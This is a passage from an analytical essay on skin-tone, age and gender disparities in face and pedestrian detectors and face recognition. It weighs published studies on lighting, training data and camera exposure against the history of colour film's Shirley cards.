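
The narrowing amounts to 0.3 percentage points, and several weaknesses in the test are large enough to produce a difference of that size.

The scoring can hide outright misses. If a detector finds no face in the original picture and none in the damaged copy, the counts match and the copy passes. Desi and Robin Pocornie complained of this kind of failure, and under the third prediction it should be most common among darker-skinned people in dim rooms. If detectors missed 1% of that group's original pictures, about 43, and nobody else's, the true gap in dim rooms would be about 1.3 points, twice the gap in bright rooms, instead of 0.3.

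Dooley and colleagues argue that their scoring isolates the effect of the damage from the detector's general performance. That suits their purpose of measuring robustness, but it discards the information most relevant to the comparison with film. They add that errors on undamaged pictures are far below 1%. Under their scoring rule, however, an undamaged picture can never count as an error, because the detector would be compared with itself.

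The hand-drawn boxes give some protection against overlooking a large failure. If the 772 pictures were spread evenly over the sample, about 50 showed darker-skinned people in dim rooms. If detectors had missed a third of those faces, the scores based on boxes would probably not have agreed so well with the counts, but a miss rate of 1% would have gone unnoticed.

The raters may also have misjudged the light. If some of the darker-skinned actors they labelled as being in dim rooms were really in bright ones, and those pictures had the lower error rate of bright rooms, the apparent error rate for darker skin in dim light would be too low. If one in twenty of the dim labels in that group were wrong in this way, the narrowing in percentage points would disappear. If one in four were wrong, the real gap in dim rooms would be about 2.1 points, more than three times the gap in bright rooms.

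Even an error rate of one in four would leave 27% of the darker-skinned group's pictures in dim rooms, compared with 21% for the lighter-skinned group. A light meter beside each actor would have removed the doubt about the lighting. The skin type labels are less prone to this problem because raters assigned them to each actor, not to each video.

Chance could also account for much of the change. The regression treats 4.8 million results as independent, although each picture supplies 225 of them, from 75 damaged copies each tested on three detectors. If a face is hard to detect because the actor has turned away, it is hard to detect in many of the copies, so the amount of evidence is closer to the number of pictures than to the number of results.

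If the share of failures typically varies by 10 percentage points between pictures, which is a rough guess, the gap between skin types in dim rooms has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about 0.27 points, nearly as large as the gap itself. The change in the gap from bright to dim rooms has a standard error of about 0.3 points, the same size as the change. With variation close to that guess, the data are compatible with a gap that stays the same, or even widens slightly, in dim rooms.

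The third prediction fails on this benchmark because the gap did not widen in dim light, but the claim that dim light narrows it is also weak. The rooms really were dim or bright, but a program added the noise to the finished pictures. In a real dark room, noise arises before the camera adjusts the tones and compresses the file. The companies may also have replaced their detectors since 2021.

### Age and gender

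The fifth prediction, that age and sex matter only through brightness, holds up less well than the third. In the main regression on Casual Conversations, the odds of an error were 13% higher for men than for women and 46% higher for the oldest age group than for the youngest, but only 10% higher for darker skin than for lighter skin.

Skin brightness is unlikely to explain all these differences. If it did, men would have to be darker than women by more than Fitzpatrick types IV to VI are darker than types I to III, and older people would have to be darker than the young by even more. No skin measurements support gaps that large, although those in the skin archive found that brightness varies a little with sex.

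Age also had the most consistent effect across the collections. On Adience, the odds of an error were 31% higher for people over 60 than for children under three. On MIAP, Amazon's detector made 145% more errors on the oldest group. The expanded study, which used average precision, also found the worst results for the oldest people in every collection.

Differences by gender are less consistent. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* compared men and women in 24 combinations of detector and collection. Men, or people whom raters took for men, did worse in 19 of them and better in four, with no difference in one. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on face recognition had mostly found more errors for women. The differences were smallest on UTKFace.

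They suggest that hair may be responsible, since longer or fuller hair makes the whole head larger in the picture and perhaps easier to find. They could not test this because the labels describe only the face, not the whole head. If the idea is right, detectors use information around the face as well as the light from the skin. Film differs in this respect because it records hair and skin separately, so a larger hairstyle does not improve the density of a cheek in the image.

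A detector that does worse on older people for reasons unrelated to brightness could do worse on darker-skinned people for similar reasons. Neither paper investigated causes, so a small gap by skin type that remains after adjusting for light could come from too few dark faces in training, weak signals from the camera, or both.

### Pedestrians by day and by night

Outdoor pictures from research on driverless cars provide a test in real darkness. The images are not artificially damaged, and people drew the boxes around the pedestrians. But they test whether a detector finds pedestrians, not faces. Clothing covers most of a pedestrian's body, so on an unlit street the colour of a coat may matter more than the colour of the skin.

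In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern used BDD100K, a large American collection of street scenes. Three paid annotators judged the skin type of each pedestrian, and the researchers kept a label if at least two agreed. The researchers excluded any pedestrian whose bounding box covered fewer than 10,000 pixels, because people could not judge skin type reliably in smaller pictures. For the final test, they labelled the pedestrians themselves, 387 with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin.

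Eight versions of two standard detectors did worse on pedestrians with darker skin, but the gap depended on how precisely they had to place the box around each person. When the box had to overlap the true box by at least three quarters, average precision was 67.1% for lighter skin and 55.9% for darker skin. When the required overlap was half, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found darker-skinned pedestrians almost as well, but placed boxes around them less accurately.

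Weak contrast between a person and the background could blur the person's outline, so the researchers analysed day and night separately. They averaged the results over a range of thresholds for the boxes. By day, average precision was 57.2% for lighter skin and 54.6% for darker skin. At night the gap reversed, with 43.3% for lighter skin and 50.8% for darker skin.

Only 15 of the night-time pedestrians had darker skin. Wilson and colleagues warn that average precision measured on a sample of 100 people is accurate only to within 17 percentage points. By the same formula, the margin for a sample of 15 is 45 points. The reversal is therefore no evidence that darkness helps detectors find people with darker skin, and the test could not have detected even a very large gap in the other direction.

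The training pictures contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned pedestrians, so errors on lighter skin had more influence on the detector. When the researchers tripled the weight of errors on darker skin during training, average precision rose from 51.8% to 53.9% for darker skin and from 54.6% to 55.8% for lighter skin. The gap shrank by about a third without any change in the pictures' light, so at least part of the gap came from training.

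A larger study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested eight pedestrian detectors. Its skin labels also came from BDD100K, and there were 3,513 of them, the same number Wilson's team had obtained for its training pictures. Across all conditions, the share of pedestrians missed differed by only 0.44% between skin types.

The researchers report that detectors could be both fairer and more accurate in some conditions, such as brighter scenes. This is consistent with the third prediction, but they assess fairness across age and gender as well as skin type, and the night-time bias they stress is between men and women. The study therefore gives no clear evidence for or against the narrowing in Casual Conversations.

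The study is sometimes cited for a stronger claim. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists a 2023 paper by Li, Chen and others called "Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street", apparently an earlier version of the same study. An overall difference of 0.44% does not support such a general title.

Age mattered far more here as well. Li and colleagues found that the detectors' miss rate was 20.14% higher for children than for adults. Children are shorter and take up less of the picture, whatever their skin tone. At night the detectors missed more women than men, the reverse of the usual result for faces. Whatever the cause, a detector's errors depend on what it has to find, so a difference between groups in one task may reverse in another.

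A decisive test of the third prediction would use faces instead of pedestrians, with hand-drawn boxes, in undamaged pictures taken at several measured light levels. The newer collections FACET (2023) and Casual Conversations v2, both from Meta (formerly Facebook), and Sony's FHIBE (2025) offer better material than was available in 2021. FACET labels each person's skin tone and the light on them, and annotators drew boxes around the people, so a person the detector missed in every version of a picture would still count as an error.

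## Training data: detectors built on the WIDER FACE images

People who compare film with software often call the training set the new Shirley card. Laboratories adjusted their printers to a light face, and engineers now fit their detectors to collections of mostly light faces, so both technologies work badly for dark faces. Leslie (2020), in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, an explainer for the Alan Turing Institute in London, traces a longer history from film chemistry and Shirley cards to unbalanced datasets. Leslie makes the more careful claim that unbalanced data is a new form of bias that arrived with data-driven software, on top of assumptions inherited from photography.

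If the slogan is right, a detector's recall on a group of people should depend on how many of their faces were in the training set, and two detectors trained on the same pictures should fail on the same people. Both claims can be checked because many face detectors are trained on the same public collection of pictures, WIDER FACE.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015) built *WIDER FACE* at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They listed kinds of event, searched Google and Bing for pictures of each, and removed near-duplicates and pictures without faces. That left 32,203 photographs with 393,703 faces, about twelve per photograph. One person drew a tight box around every recognisable face, from forehead to chin, and two others checked it. The team wanted variety in size, pose and how much of the face was hidden. They did not record anyone's skin tone, ethnicity, age or sex. Nobody chose a standard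 face, and the mix of people is whatever the search engines returned.

### How a rare kind of face gets a low score

Training adjusts a network to reduce its total penalty for wrong or uncertain scores. When a real face gets a score p between 0 and 1, the usual penalty is −ln(p), which is small when p is near 1 and grows quickly as p falls.

Suppose a training set has 950 faces of a common kind, which score 0.90, and 50 of a rare kind, which score 0.70. One possible change to the network would raise the common faces to 0.92 and lower the rare ones to 0.50. This would reduce the penalty for the common faces by 20.9 and increase the penalty for the rare ones by 16.8. The total penalty falls, so training makes the change. If the detector reports every face that scores above 0.6, it now misses all the rare faces and finds no more of the common ones than before.

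This trade-off is not inevitable, because a large enough network can often raise both scores. A rare kind of face may also score well with few or no training examples, since it has eyes, a nose and a mouth like any other. Experiments are needed to measure how much rarity lowers a face's score.

Faces that the annotators overlooked can harm a detector more than faces that are rare in its training data. The WIDER FACE researchers taught their program what is not a face by cutting random patches from the training pictures and keeping those that overlapped no boxed face by half or more. An unboxed face could therefore end up as an example of background, and checking the existing boxes does not reliably reveal the missing one. Annotators are most likely to overlook a dark face in a dim corner, which film also recorded worst. Poorly exposed photographs could therefore train a detector to ignore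 dark faces, even in a collection with equal numbers of dark- and light-skinned people.

### Leaving one group out

*WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing labels. One annotator judged from appearance whether each face was Asian, Black, Indian or White, and male or female. The researchers dropped any picture containing a face that was tiny, very blurred or mostly hidden, or that the annotator was unsure how to label. They report 16,256 labelled images. That figure probably counts individual faces, because WIDER FACE has published boxes for only about 16,100 photographs. White people make up 71% of the total and the other three groups 9% to 10% each.

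The researchers then trained YOLOv5, a fast and widely used detector, leaving out one ethnic group at a time. Every version had the same number of training images, so none was at a disadvantage from having less data. They trained each version three times and averaged the results. They tested every version on the same pictures, chosen so that no group's were harder than another's. The recall figures below are averages over several thresholds for box overlap, from 0.5 to 0.65.

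| Group left out of training | Recall, Asian | Recall, Black | Recall, Indian | Recall, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.895 |
| Black | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| Indian | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.894 |

The detector missed 135 to 143 of every 1,000 Black faces in the test when its training set included Black faces, and 165 when it did not. Removing every Black face from the training set therefore lowered recall on Black faces by two to three percentage points.

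Including Black faces in the training data removed less than half of the recall gap. The gap between Black faces and the average of the other three groups fell from 7.5 points to 4.2 or 5.3, a reduction of between 30% and 44%. Recall on Black faces was still 3 to 4 points below recall on White faces and 4 to 6 points below recall on Asian and Indian faces.

### Numbers and brightness both give the wrong order

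The other columns give the slogan less support. When the researchers left out Asian faces, recall on Asian faces was 0.920, higher than in either version that included them. Recall on Indian faces was also 0.920 when they were left out, no lower than when they were included. Of the three groups with nearly equal shares of the pictures, only one had lower recall when it was left out.

White faces made up 71% of the pictures but ranked third of the four groups in every version. This differs from what the Shirley card precedent would suggest, since a printer adjusted to a pale face should at least reproduce pale faces well.

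Brightness alone doesn't explain this order either. Indian skin is on average darker than White skin, so the detection rate for Indian faces should fall between the rates for White and Black faces. Instead, the detector found Indian faces more often than White ones every time, by at least two points. The film account would fit better if only the darkest faces lost enough detail to matter, as happens on the toe of a film's curve, but it would then predict equal rates for Indian and White faces, not a higher rate for Indian faces.

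The photographs themselves may explain the rest. Matching the test pictures for difficulty makes blur or crowding a less likely cause. But pictures from search engines come without light readings, so nobody could match the groups for how much light each face sent to the camera. Eyes and eyebrows also stand out less against very dark skin, so a detector that relies on that contrast would have a weaker signal even in a well-exposed picture.

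The labels record ethnicity, not how dark a face looks, so they can't show whether the Black faces that detectors missed were the dark-looking ones. Moussi and colleagues give a sensible reason for not labelling skin tone, which is that it can look quite different under different lighting, as in the two pictures of Barack Obama they print. The annotator was probably unsure most often about dimly lit faces. If so, dropping the pictures the annotator was unsure about removed many of the faces that detectors would be most likely to miss, judging by the history of colour film.

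The sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain. If a fifth of the Black faces were used for testing, the test included about 330 of them, and a difference of two to three points amounts to seven to ten faces. Recall near 0.86 on 330 faces has a standard error of 1.9 points. Training each version three times reduces random variation from training but adds no faces to the test. The gap between Black faces and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller effect of removing Black faces is less certain.

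The same paper repeats the experiment by sex. Leaving women out of the training data lowered the detection rate for women by 1.5 percentage points, and leaving men out lowered the rate for men by 1.9, so including each group helped the detector find that group. But a detector trained only on men's faces still found more of the women in the test (74.5%) than of the men (73.1%). That fits the earlier finding by Dooley and co-authors that detectors mostly did worse on men.

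### From a tenth to a quarter

The experiment cut Black faces from about a tenth of the pictures to none. It did not test raising their share to a quarter, as balancing four groups would. If each added face helped as much as the first ones did, that increase would bring another three to four and a half points, enough to close the gap with White faces. The first examples usually help most, so the real gain would probably be smaller, but WIDER-FAIR does not measure it.

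A group removed from the dataset may also still appear in earlier training data. Engineers usually start YOLOv5 from a network already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs that includes many people. If Moussi and colleagues did the same, the version without Black faces had still been trained on images of some Black people, and the loss from excluding them entirely would be greater than two to three points.

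The experiments don't include a detector trained without White faces. Training one would show whether recall for White faces, the majority, depends on how many are in the training data, but keeping the training sets equal in size would mean cutting each to under a third of the collection.

Balanced training data had already been tried in 2022 with an earlier dataset, Fair Face Localization with Attributes (F2LA), which has 1,200 pictures with a box and ten labels for each face. Tests of four existing detectors found a disparity between skin tones, which fell from 8.44 to 5.60 points after further training on a balanced set. That reduction of a third is close to what WIDER-FAIR implies, and again most of the gap remained. The test had only 288 faces, so finding or missing a handful more could produce a change of that size.

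The detectors also had lower accuracy on men, but loosely drawn boxes account for part of this. If either the detector's box or the reference box fits the face tightly and the other is 30% wider and 30% taller, the tight box covers 59% of the loose one. At an overlap threshold of 0.5 the face counts as found, but at 0.6 it counts as missed, even though the detector put its box in the right place. If loose boxes are more common around men's faces, measured accuracy on men drops even when the detector finds every man. The same problem could affect a comparison of skin tones wherever the edge of a dark face is hard for the annotator or the detector to locate.

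Racially balanced training data has a better record in classifying faces than in detecting them. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, collected 108,501 faces spread fairly evenly over seven racial groups. They trained the same network on their set and on three older ones to judge whether a face was male or female. With FairFace, accuracy varied between racial groups by a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with 5.6 for a network trained on LFWA+, which is mostly white. But they gathered the faces by running an existing face detector over a large photo archive, which left out any face the detector missed. FairFace can therefore show that balance helps a program classify faces it has already been given, but not that it helps a program detect them.

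### Reweighting the same pictures

Engineers can also keep the same faces and change how much each one counts in training. In a 2022 Amazon study, *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems*, Yang, Gupta and colleagues paid annotators to judge the skin tone, age and gender of about 37,000 faces in WIDER FACE. Three people judged each face, and the majority decided. The team then tested RetinaFace, a popular detector, with two networks, a small one suited to phones and a larger, more accurate one.

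Recall was lower for darker skin and rose with the size of the group in the training pictures. This is the best support for the slogan in any of these studies. But the darker groups were also the rarer ones, so darkness itself could have produced the same pattern. Comparing age groups separates these two explanations better, and there recall did not follow group size. Children and teenagers were a small group but had the highest recall of all. The Amazon researchers think this is because many pictures of this group are clean portraits with the face in the centre. The kind of picture a group appears in can evidently matter more than the number of pictures.

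The simplest remedy they tried weights each face in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In the example with 950 common faces and 50 rare ones, each common face would count for one nineteenth as much as each rare one. The harmful change would then remove 1.1 in penalties and add 16.8, so training would not make it.

A second method adds a program that predicts a person's group from the same image features the detector uses. Training then penalises the detector more the closer its settings are to that program's. The detector can still use a feature such as glasses, which is linked to age but helps to locate a face.

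The next table gives the standard deviation of recall between skin tones, in percentage points.

| Network | Ordinary training | Reweighted faces | Separated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.31 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Large | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Reweighting cut the spread by a quarter on the small network without lowering recall, and the better method on the large network cut it by a sixth. Because the photographs stayed the same, these reductions show that training affects the gap. But no method removed the gap, and reweighting slightly increased the spread between age groups on the small network, from 1.54 to 1.69.

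In the first column, switching from the small network to the large one reduced the spread from 1.31 to 0.96, with the same pictures and ordinary training. This was a slightly larger reduction than reweighting achieved. A company that uses a small network on a phone to save power may therefore widen the gap between skin tones without changing its training data.

### The same pictures and opposite errors

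Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tested detectors on FHIBE, Sony's collection of 10,318 pictures of people who consented and described themselves. They compared groups defined by pronoun, skin type and ancestry. RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with type II skin. MTCNN, an older detector, did best on women of African ancestry with type II skin, and worst on men of European ancestry with type IV skin. ("Men" and "women" here stand for people who use he and she.)

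The commonly used versions of both detectors were trained on WIDER FACE. If Sony's team used those, the same photographs produced two detectors that did worst on quite different groups, which a single reference card in a laboratory could not have done. RetinaFace's worst group, Type II, is also light-skinned, so too little light from the face is a poor explanation for that result. These groups are the extremes among many, some with as few as ten people, though the researchers kept only differences that passed a strict statistical test.

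They also looked for the cause of RetinaFace's lower accuracy on men. One significant factor was the lack of visible hair, which often meant baldness in pictures of men and usually meant a close-fitting head covering that left the outline of the face clear in pictures of women. Dooley and co-authors suspected a cause of this kind but had no labels to test it. A developer who knew about it could add bald heads to the training set, which would help more than adding men in general.

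Detectors of whole people disagree in the same way. On FACET, Meta's test collection, Xiang and colleagues found higher accuracy for lighter skin. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that another detector, YOLO11, had higher recall for darker skin on FACET. Its developers trained it on COCO, which earlier research had criticised as biased. Evidently, the make-up of a training set does not determine even whether a detector does worse on lighter or darker skin. On the FHIBE collection, Xiang and colleagues found higher accuracy for darker skin. They traced much of the conflict between their FACET and FHIBE results to pose and to how much of the body was visible.

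### A card and a training set

A Shirley card was a single picture, and a critic could see what was wrong with it. The card affected only the printing, and a technician who adjusted the printer to suit it shifted every print in a predictable direction.

A training set is a distribution of faces, poses and lighting, with no single face as the standard. Its effect depends on the network, the weights and the boxes. Recall in WIDER-FAIR didn't follow the face counts. White faces didn't have the highest recall, and the three minorities didn't have about equally low recall, as the counts would have led one to expect. Counting is still useful because a group with no faces in the test set will have no measured recall, but only testing each finished detector shows whom it misses.

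Kodak's test scenes are the closest thing in the history of film to a training set, because they too shaped the product itself. A better emulsion could not improve film already loaded in cameras or negatives already exposed, whereas a company can retrain a detector and send it to millions of phones without replacing a camera. The new version can also search photographs taken years earlier for faces that the old one missed.

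A detector can find only what the sensor recorded. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of programs that look for missing people in aerial pictures, suggests how far retraining can help in poor light. One detector found about 88% of the people in clear pictures but only about 20% after the mildest artificial darkening. Retraining detectors with darkened copies of the training pictures only partly restored the share of people they found when the test pictures were darker than any used in training. *AegisBench* concludes that the sensor may account for a real share of the loss, because the pixels in the darkest pictures may no longer hold enough detail to find a person.

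## Exposure at capture: mugshots and webcams

Police mugshots are the closest digital equivalent of picture day at Ibarionex Perello's school, where the photographer used one exposure for every child. They can be used to test the fourth prediction, that exposing correctly for the darker face removes most of the gap. But the mugshot evidence is about face recognition, not detection, because the software compares faces it has already found.

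### One set of lamps

*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* examines 127,319 pictures from MORPH, a collection of mugshots from public records. The sitters face the camera in front of a plain grey background, under similar indoor lighting. The researchers measure the brightness of a face by averaging the pixel values of the skin, mostly on the forehead and upper cheeks, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). They leave out the eyes and eyebrows, the nose because it shines, and everything below the nose because of beards.

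The average pixel value is 138.7 for African-American men and 143.5 for African-American women, against 188.3 for Caucasian men and 191.4 for Caucasian women. Pixel values are not proportional to light, because picture files reserve more of the scale for dark tones. If these files use the usual encoding, the averages for the two groups are about one stop apart. That is less than the 1.4-stop gap in the skin archive, perhaps because the cameras compressed bright tones or adjusted a little for each sitter.

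The researchers propose a target range of 160 to 205, where faces show the most variation in brightness. About 60% of the pictures of Caucasians fall within it (62% for men and 59% for women), compared with 24% for African-American men and 28% for African-American women.

With the same encoding, the target range is only about 0.8 of a stop wide, so no single setting can bring both average faces within it. Raising the average African-American man's face from 139 to 160 takes nearly half a stop more light, which would move the average Caucasian man's face from 188 to about 217. The class photographs had the same problem, but a police photographer takes one person at a time and can change the light for each, as the researchers recommend.

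Their target range includes the average brightness of white faces in the collection but excludes the average for Black faces. A camera that always hit it would make a dark-skinned sitter look about as bright as a light-skinned one, but passport photograph rules call for natural skin tones. The researchers chose the range because variation peaked in or near it for all four groups, not by taking white faces as the standard. Still, the best exposure for a matching program may not produce the most accurate portrait.

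### Too dark and too bright

The study sorts the pictures by brightness into the darkest 5%, the next 10%, the middle 70%, the next 10% and the brightest 5%. It calls the darkest group "strongly under-exposed" and the brightest "strongly over-exposed", but a very dark face can fall into the darkest group even when the exposure is right, so the labels mix skin tone with exposure.

The researchers then compared pictures of different people using two matching programs, the published method ArcFace and an unnamed commercial product. Each program scores how similar two pictures are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers set each program's threshold so that about one in 10,000 pairs of different Caucasian men would match by mistake, and used the same threshold for everyone else.

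False matches increased at both ends of the brightness scale. With ArcFace, the false match rate for African-American men rose 24%, from 0.0374% when both pictures had middle brightness to 0.0462% when both were strongly under-exposed. For Caucasian men, it rose 166%, from 0.0096% at middle brightness to 0.0255% when both pictures were strongly over-exposed. The commercial program's rates rose 50% and 73% in the same comparisons.

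The proposed explanation is that a face with little variation in brightness gives a program less with which to tell people apart. The study measures this variation as

variation = Σ |B − B̄| × P(B),

where B is a brightness level, B̄ the average for the face, and P(B) the share of skin pixels at that level. The result is the typical distance of a pixel from the average. For African-American men it falls from 35.0 at middle brightness to 24.5 in the darkest pictures, and for Caucasian men from 34.7 to 25.3 in the brightest. These losses are almost equal, at 30% and 27%, yet ArcFace's false matches rose about seven times as much in the second case. Lost variation may well contribute, but it does not predict the size of the effect.

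Too much light also caused errors on dark skin. When both photos in a comparison of African-American men were moderately over-exposed, ArcFace's false match rate was 0.0919%, about 2.5 times the rate at middle brightness. Accounts of Shirley cards concentrate on dark faces that lost detail to under-exposure, in the toe of the film curve, but in these mugshots over-exposure, the digital equivalent of the curve's shoulder, caused more errors.

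Pairs with one dark and one bright picture produced fewer false matches than pairs at middle brightness. With ArcFace, the reduction was 45% for Caucasian men and 55% for African-American men. This is not an overall benefit, because a large difference in brightness also lowers the score for two pictures of the same person, which makes the program more likely to reject a true match.

### Equal brightness, unequal errors

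If exposure caused the racial gap in false matches, the gap should shrink among pictures of similar brightness. The next table gives the rates when both pictures come from the middle group.

| People compared | ArcFace | Commercial program |
|---|---|---|
| African-American women | 0.3273% | 0.0263% |
| Caucasian women | 0.0359% | 0.0528% |
| African-American men | 0.0374% | 0.0034% |
| Caucasian men | 0.0096% | 0.0096% |

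ArcFace confused African-American women with one another about nine times as often as it did Caucasian women. The commercial program confused African-American women half as often as Caucasian women. The order also reversed for men. Both programs compared the same photographs, so the light in those photographs cannot explain the reversal.

At middle brightness, the measure of variation is almost the same for African-American women (34.5) and Caucasian men (34.7), but ArcFace's false match rate is 34 times as high for the women. The rate is also nearly nine times as high for African-American women as for African-American men, although the two groups' average face brightness differs by only about five points out of 255.

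Excluding the badly exposed pictures would not reduce ArcFace's racial disparity either. Averaged across the study's brightness categories, weighted by number of pairs, its false match rate is about 0.327% for African-American women and 0.041% for Caucasian women. In the middle brightness category alone, the rates are 0.327% and 0.036%, so the ratio rises from 8 to 9. Very dark pairs are too rare to affect the average much, and pairs of unequal brightness offset them by producing fewer false matches.

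The middle category is broad, and African-American women's pictures may still be darker within it. That could explain part of ArcFace's gap, but not the commercial program's opposite result. Nobody outside the company knows what pictures it used to train that program. The researchers say only that ArcFace's training set did not overlap with MORPH.

*FRTE Demographics*, a summary of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a likelier cause. It explains that false match rates differ between groups even in good photographs when a program's similarity scores run higher for one group than for another. This can happen when the training pictures include too few members of a group. A threshold chosen for Caucasian men then accepts too many false matches in a group whose scores run higher, however well lit the photographs are, so the fourth prediction fails for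 false matches.

### Two pictures of the same person

Exposure is more strongly linked to the opposite error, a missed match, where the program fails to connect two pictures of one person. NIST lists underexposed dark skin and overexposed fair skin among the causes. In its 2022 report, quoted in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, NIST says that dark skin has "more challenging dynamic range capture requirements" and that underexposure leaves the program with less information.

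As in the class photographs, dynamic range becomes a problem only when the picture contains something much brighter than the face. In a portrait of one person, this may be a shiny patch on the forehead, which contrasts more with dark skin than with light skin.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 recognition programs for NIST on 18.27 million pictures. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches. In pictures from US border crossings, missed matches were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean than for others. The NIST team attributes this difference to how the pictures were taken, since police used a set-up designed to photograph people of all races well, while border officers worked quickly and their pictures often fell short of the standards.

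This looks like a large-scale example of the fourth prediction, but the two sets of pictures also show different people. NIST did not measure skin tone or look for causes. It says the mugshot result might reflect shorter intervals between photographs, because ageing makes people harder to match.

*Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on MORPH, found that a face-matching program did worse on Caucasian women than on African-American women, the reverse of the usual account of film. When the program compared pictures of the same woman, the average similarity was about 0.72 for Caucasian women and 0.76 for African-American women, where a higher score is better. Many of the Caucasian women's pictures were overexposed. Of the Caucasian women's pictures whose skin brightness had a single peak, 40% had at least a quarter of the skin so close to white that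 it had lost detail.

The team tried three ways of choosing pairs of pictures with more comparable lighting. One matched the two groups on the difference in brightness within each pair and kept the pairs with the smallest differences. The gap between the groups' scores shrank by 24% with 10,000 pairs from each group and by 47% with the best 1,000. In one version, leaving out pictures with a single brightness peak shrank the gap slightly more, by 58%. Scores improved for both groups, including African-American women.

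Selecting pictures by brightness gives weaker evidence than changing the lighting, because two pictures of nearly equal brightness may resemble each other only because they came from the same camera or were taken on dates close together. Even so, Pangelinan and colleagues give reasonable evidence that exposure accounts for part of the gap in missed matches. African-American women did better on average although only 28% of their pictures were in the target range, so a face doesn't have to be in that range to match well.

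### The same matcher with eleven cameras

Researchers can separate the camera's effect from the program's by sending pictures from several cameras to one program. Cook, Howard and colleagues did this in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), using 11 commercial capture systems at a test centre in Maryland that works for the US Department of Homeland Security. Sirotin and Vemury (2021), summarising the work, report that match scores between pictures of the same person were higher for people with lighter faces, and that the size of this effect depended on the capture system. Lightness also predicted the scores better than race did.

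The same program scored all the pictures, so the variation between systems suggests a difference in how they captured images. A biased matcher alone would not produce a large effect with one camera and a small one with another. This is better evidence for the physical account than MORPH, because the measure is the lightness of the person's face, not only the brightness of a picture.

Later tests at the centre repeated the result on a larger scale. The team looked for the personal characteristics that best explained the scores for 148 combinations of camera and matcher. Lightness was among them in 61% of the combinations and race in only 6%. Men scored higher than women in many combinations, but in far fewer when both pictures were taken on the same day. Sirotin and Vemury suggest that women's appearance changes more over time, a cause unrelated to exposure.

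*Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022), a set of slides, adds that skin tone was linked to score among volunteers who identified as Black but not among those who identified as white. This would be expected from a film curve, because small differences in light matter most near the toe. The best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, so the loss is avoidable.

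### Missed faces at a kiosk

The most direct evidence about detection comes from the same test centre. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) tested two kiosks for processing travellers on 624 volunteers. The first kiosk failed to get a usable picture of two people, and the second failed with 44. The second kiosk found faces with a free program from the software library OpenCV. That program is descended from the Viola and Jones detector, which compares patches of light and dark.

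To find out whether the detector was responsible, the researchers ran it and two others on the first kiosk's pictures and on enrolment photographs of the same people, taken to identity-document standards.

| Detector | Faces missed in kiosk pictures | Faces missed in enrolment photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, older method | 8.36% | 0.32% |
| Dlib, older method | 4.02% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

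The team had measured each volunteer's skin with a colour meter on both temples, so the picture's lighting could not distort the skin tone label. For someone with no glasses or head covering, their model of the OpenCV detector's misses in the kiosk pictures is

ln(odds of a miss) = −4.00 − 1.00 × z,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the person's skin is lighter than average. Each standard deviation darker multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The lightest volunteer, at z = 1.89, has a 0.28% chance of a miss. For the darkest, at z = −2.87, the chance is 24%, with a standard error of eight percentage points.

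That detector missed only two people in total in the enrolment photographs, so the gap nearly vanished with better pictures, as the fourth prediction requires. But the volunteers had also taken off their glasses and hats, faced the camera and kept a neutral expression, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better exposure.

The neural network found every face in the kiosk pictures too, so replacing the detector worked as well as retaking the photograph. The kiosk pictures must have contained enough detail to detect a face, even for the darkest skin, but the older detectors could not use it.

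The fifth prediction, that age and sex matter only through brightness, fits the OpenCV detector's results fairly well. Adding age, sex or race did not improve the model once it included skin lightness, glasses and head coverings. With Dlib, however, height had the largest effect, with an estimated miss rate of 0.02% for the shortest volunteer and 23% for the tallest, perhaps because of the camera angle.

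### How a webcam sets its exposure

A webcam has no photographer, so a program sets the exposure. The simplest programs measure the average brightness of a frame, compare it with a target, and adjust the shutter time or amplification for the next frame. The brightness settles after a few frames. A longer shutter time collects more light, but a webcam that sends 30 frames a second cannot keep the shutter open for more than a thirtieth of a second, so it can only brighten the picture further by amplifying the signal.

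Suppose a face fills a fifth of the frame and a pale wall that reflects 50% of the light fills the rest. A light-skinned face reflects 29% and a dark-skinned one 11%, the averages in the skin archive. The program sets the exposure so that either the whole picture or the face alone averages a quarter of the sensor's maximum.

| Program measures | Sitter | Face, share of maximum | Wall, share of maximum |
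|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | Light skin | 16% | 27% |
| Whole picture | Dark skin | 7% | 30% |
| Face only | Light skin | 25% | 43% |
| Face only | Dark skin | 25% | 100%, detail lost |

With the first method, the wall dominates the average, so replacing the light face with the dark one lengthens the exposure by only about 8%, or a tenth of a stop. The dark face needs an increase of 1.4 stops. The second method gives both faces the same brightness, as a careful portrait photographer would, but the wall behind the darker person turns blank white.

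### Richard and Alexis

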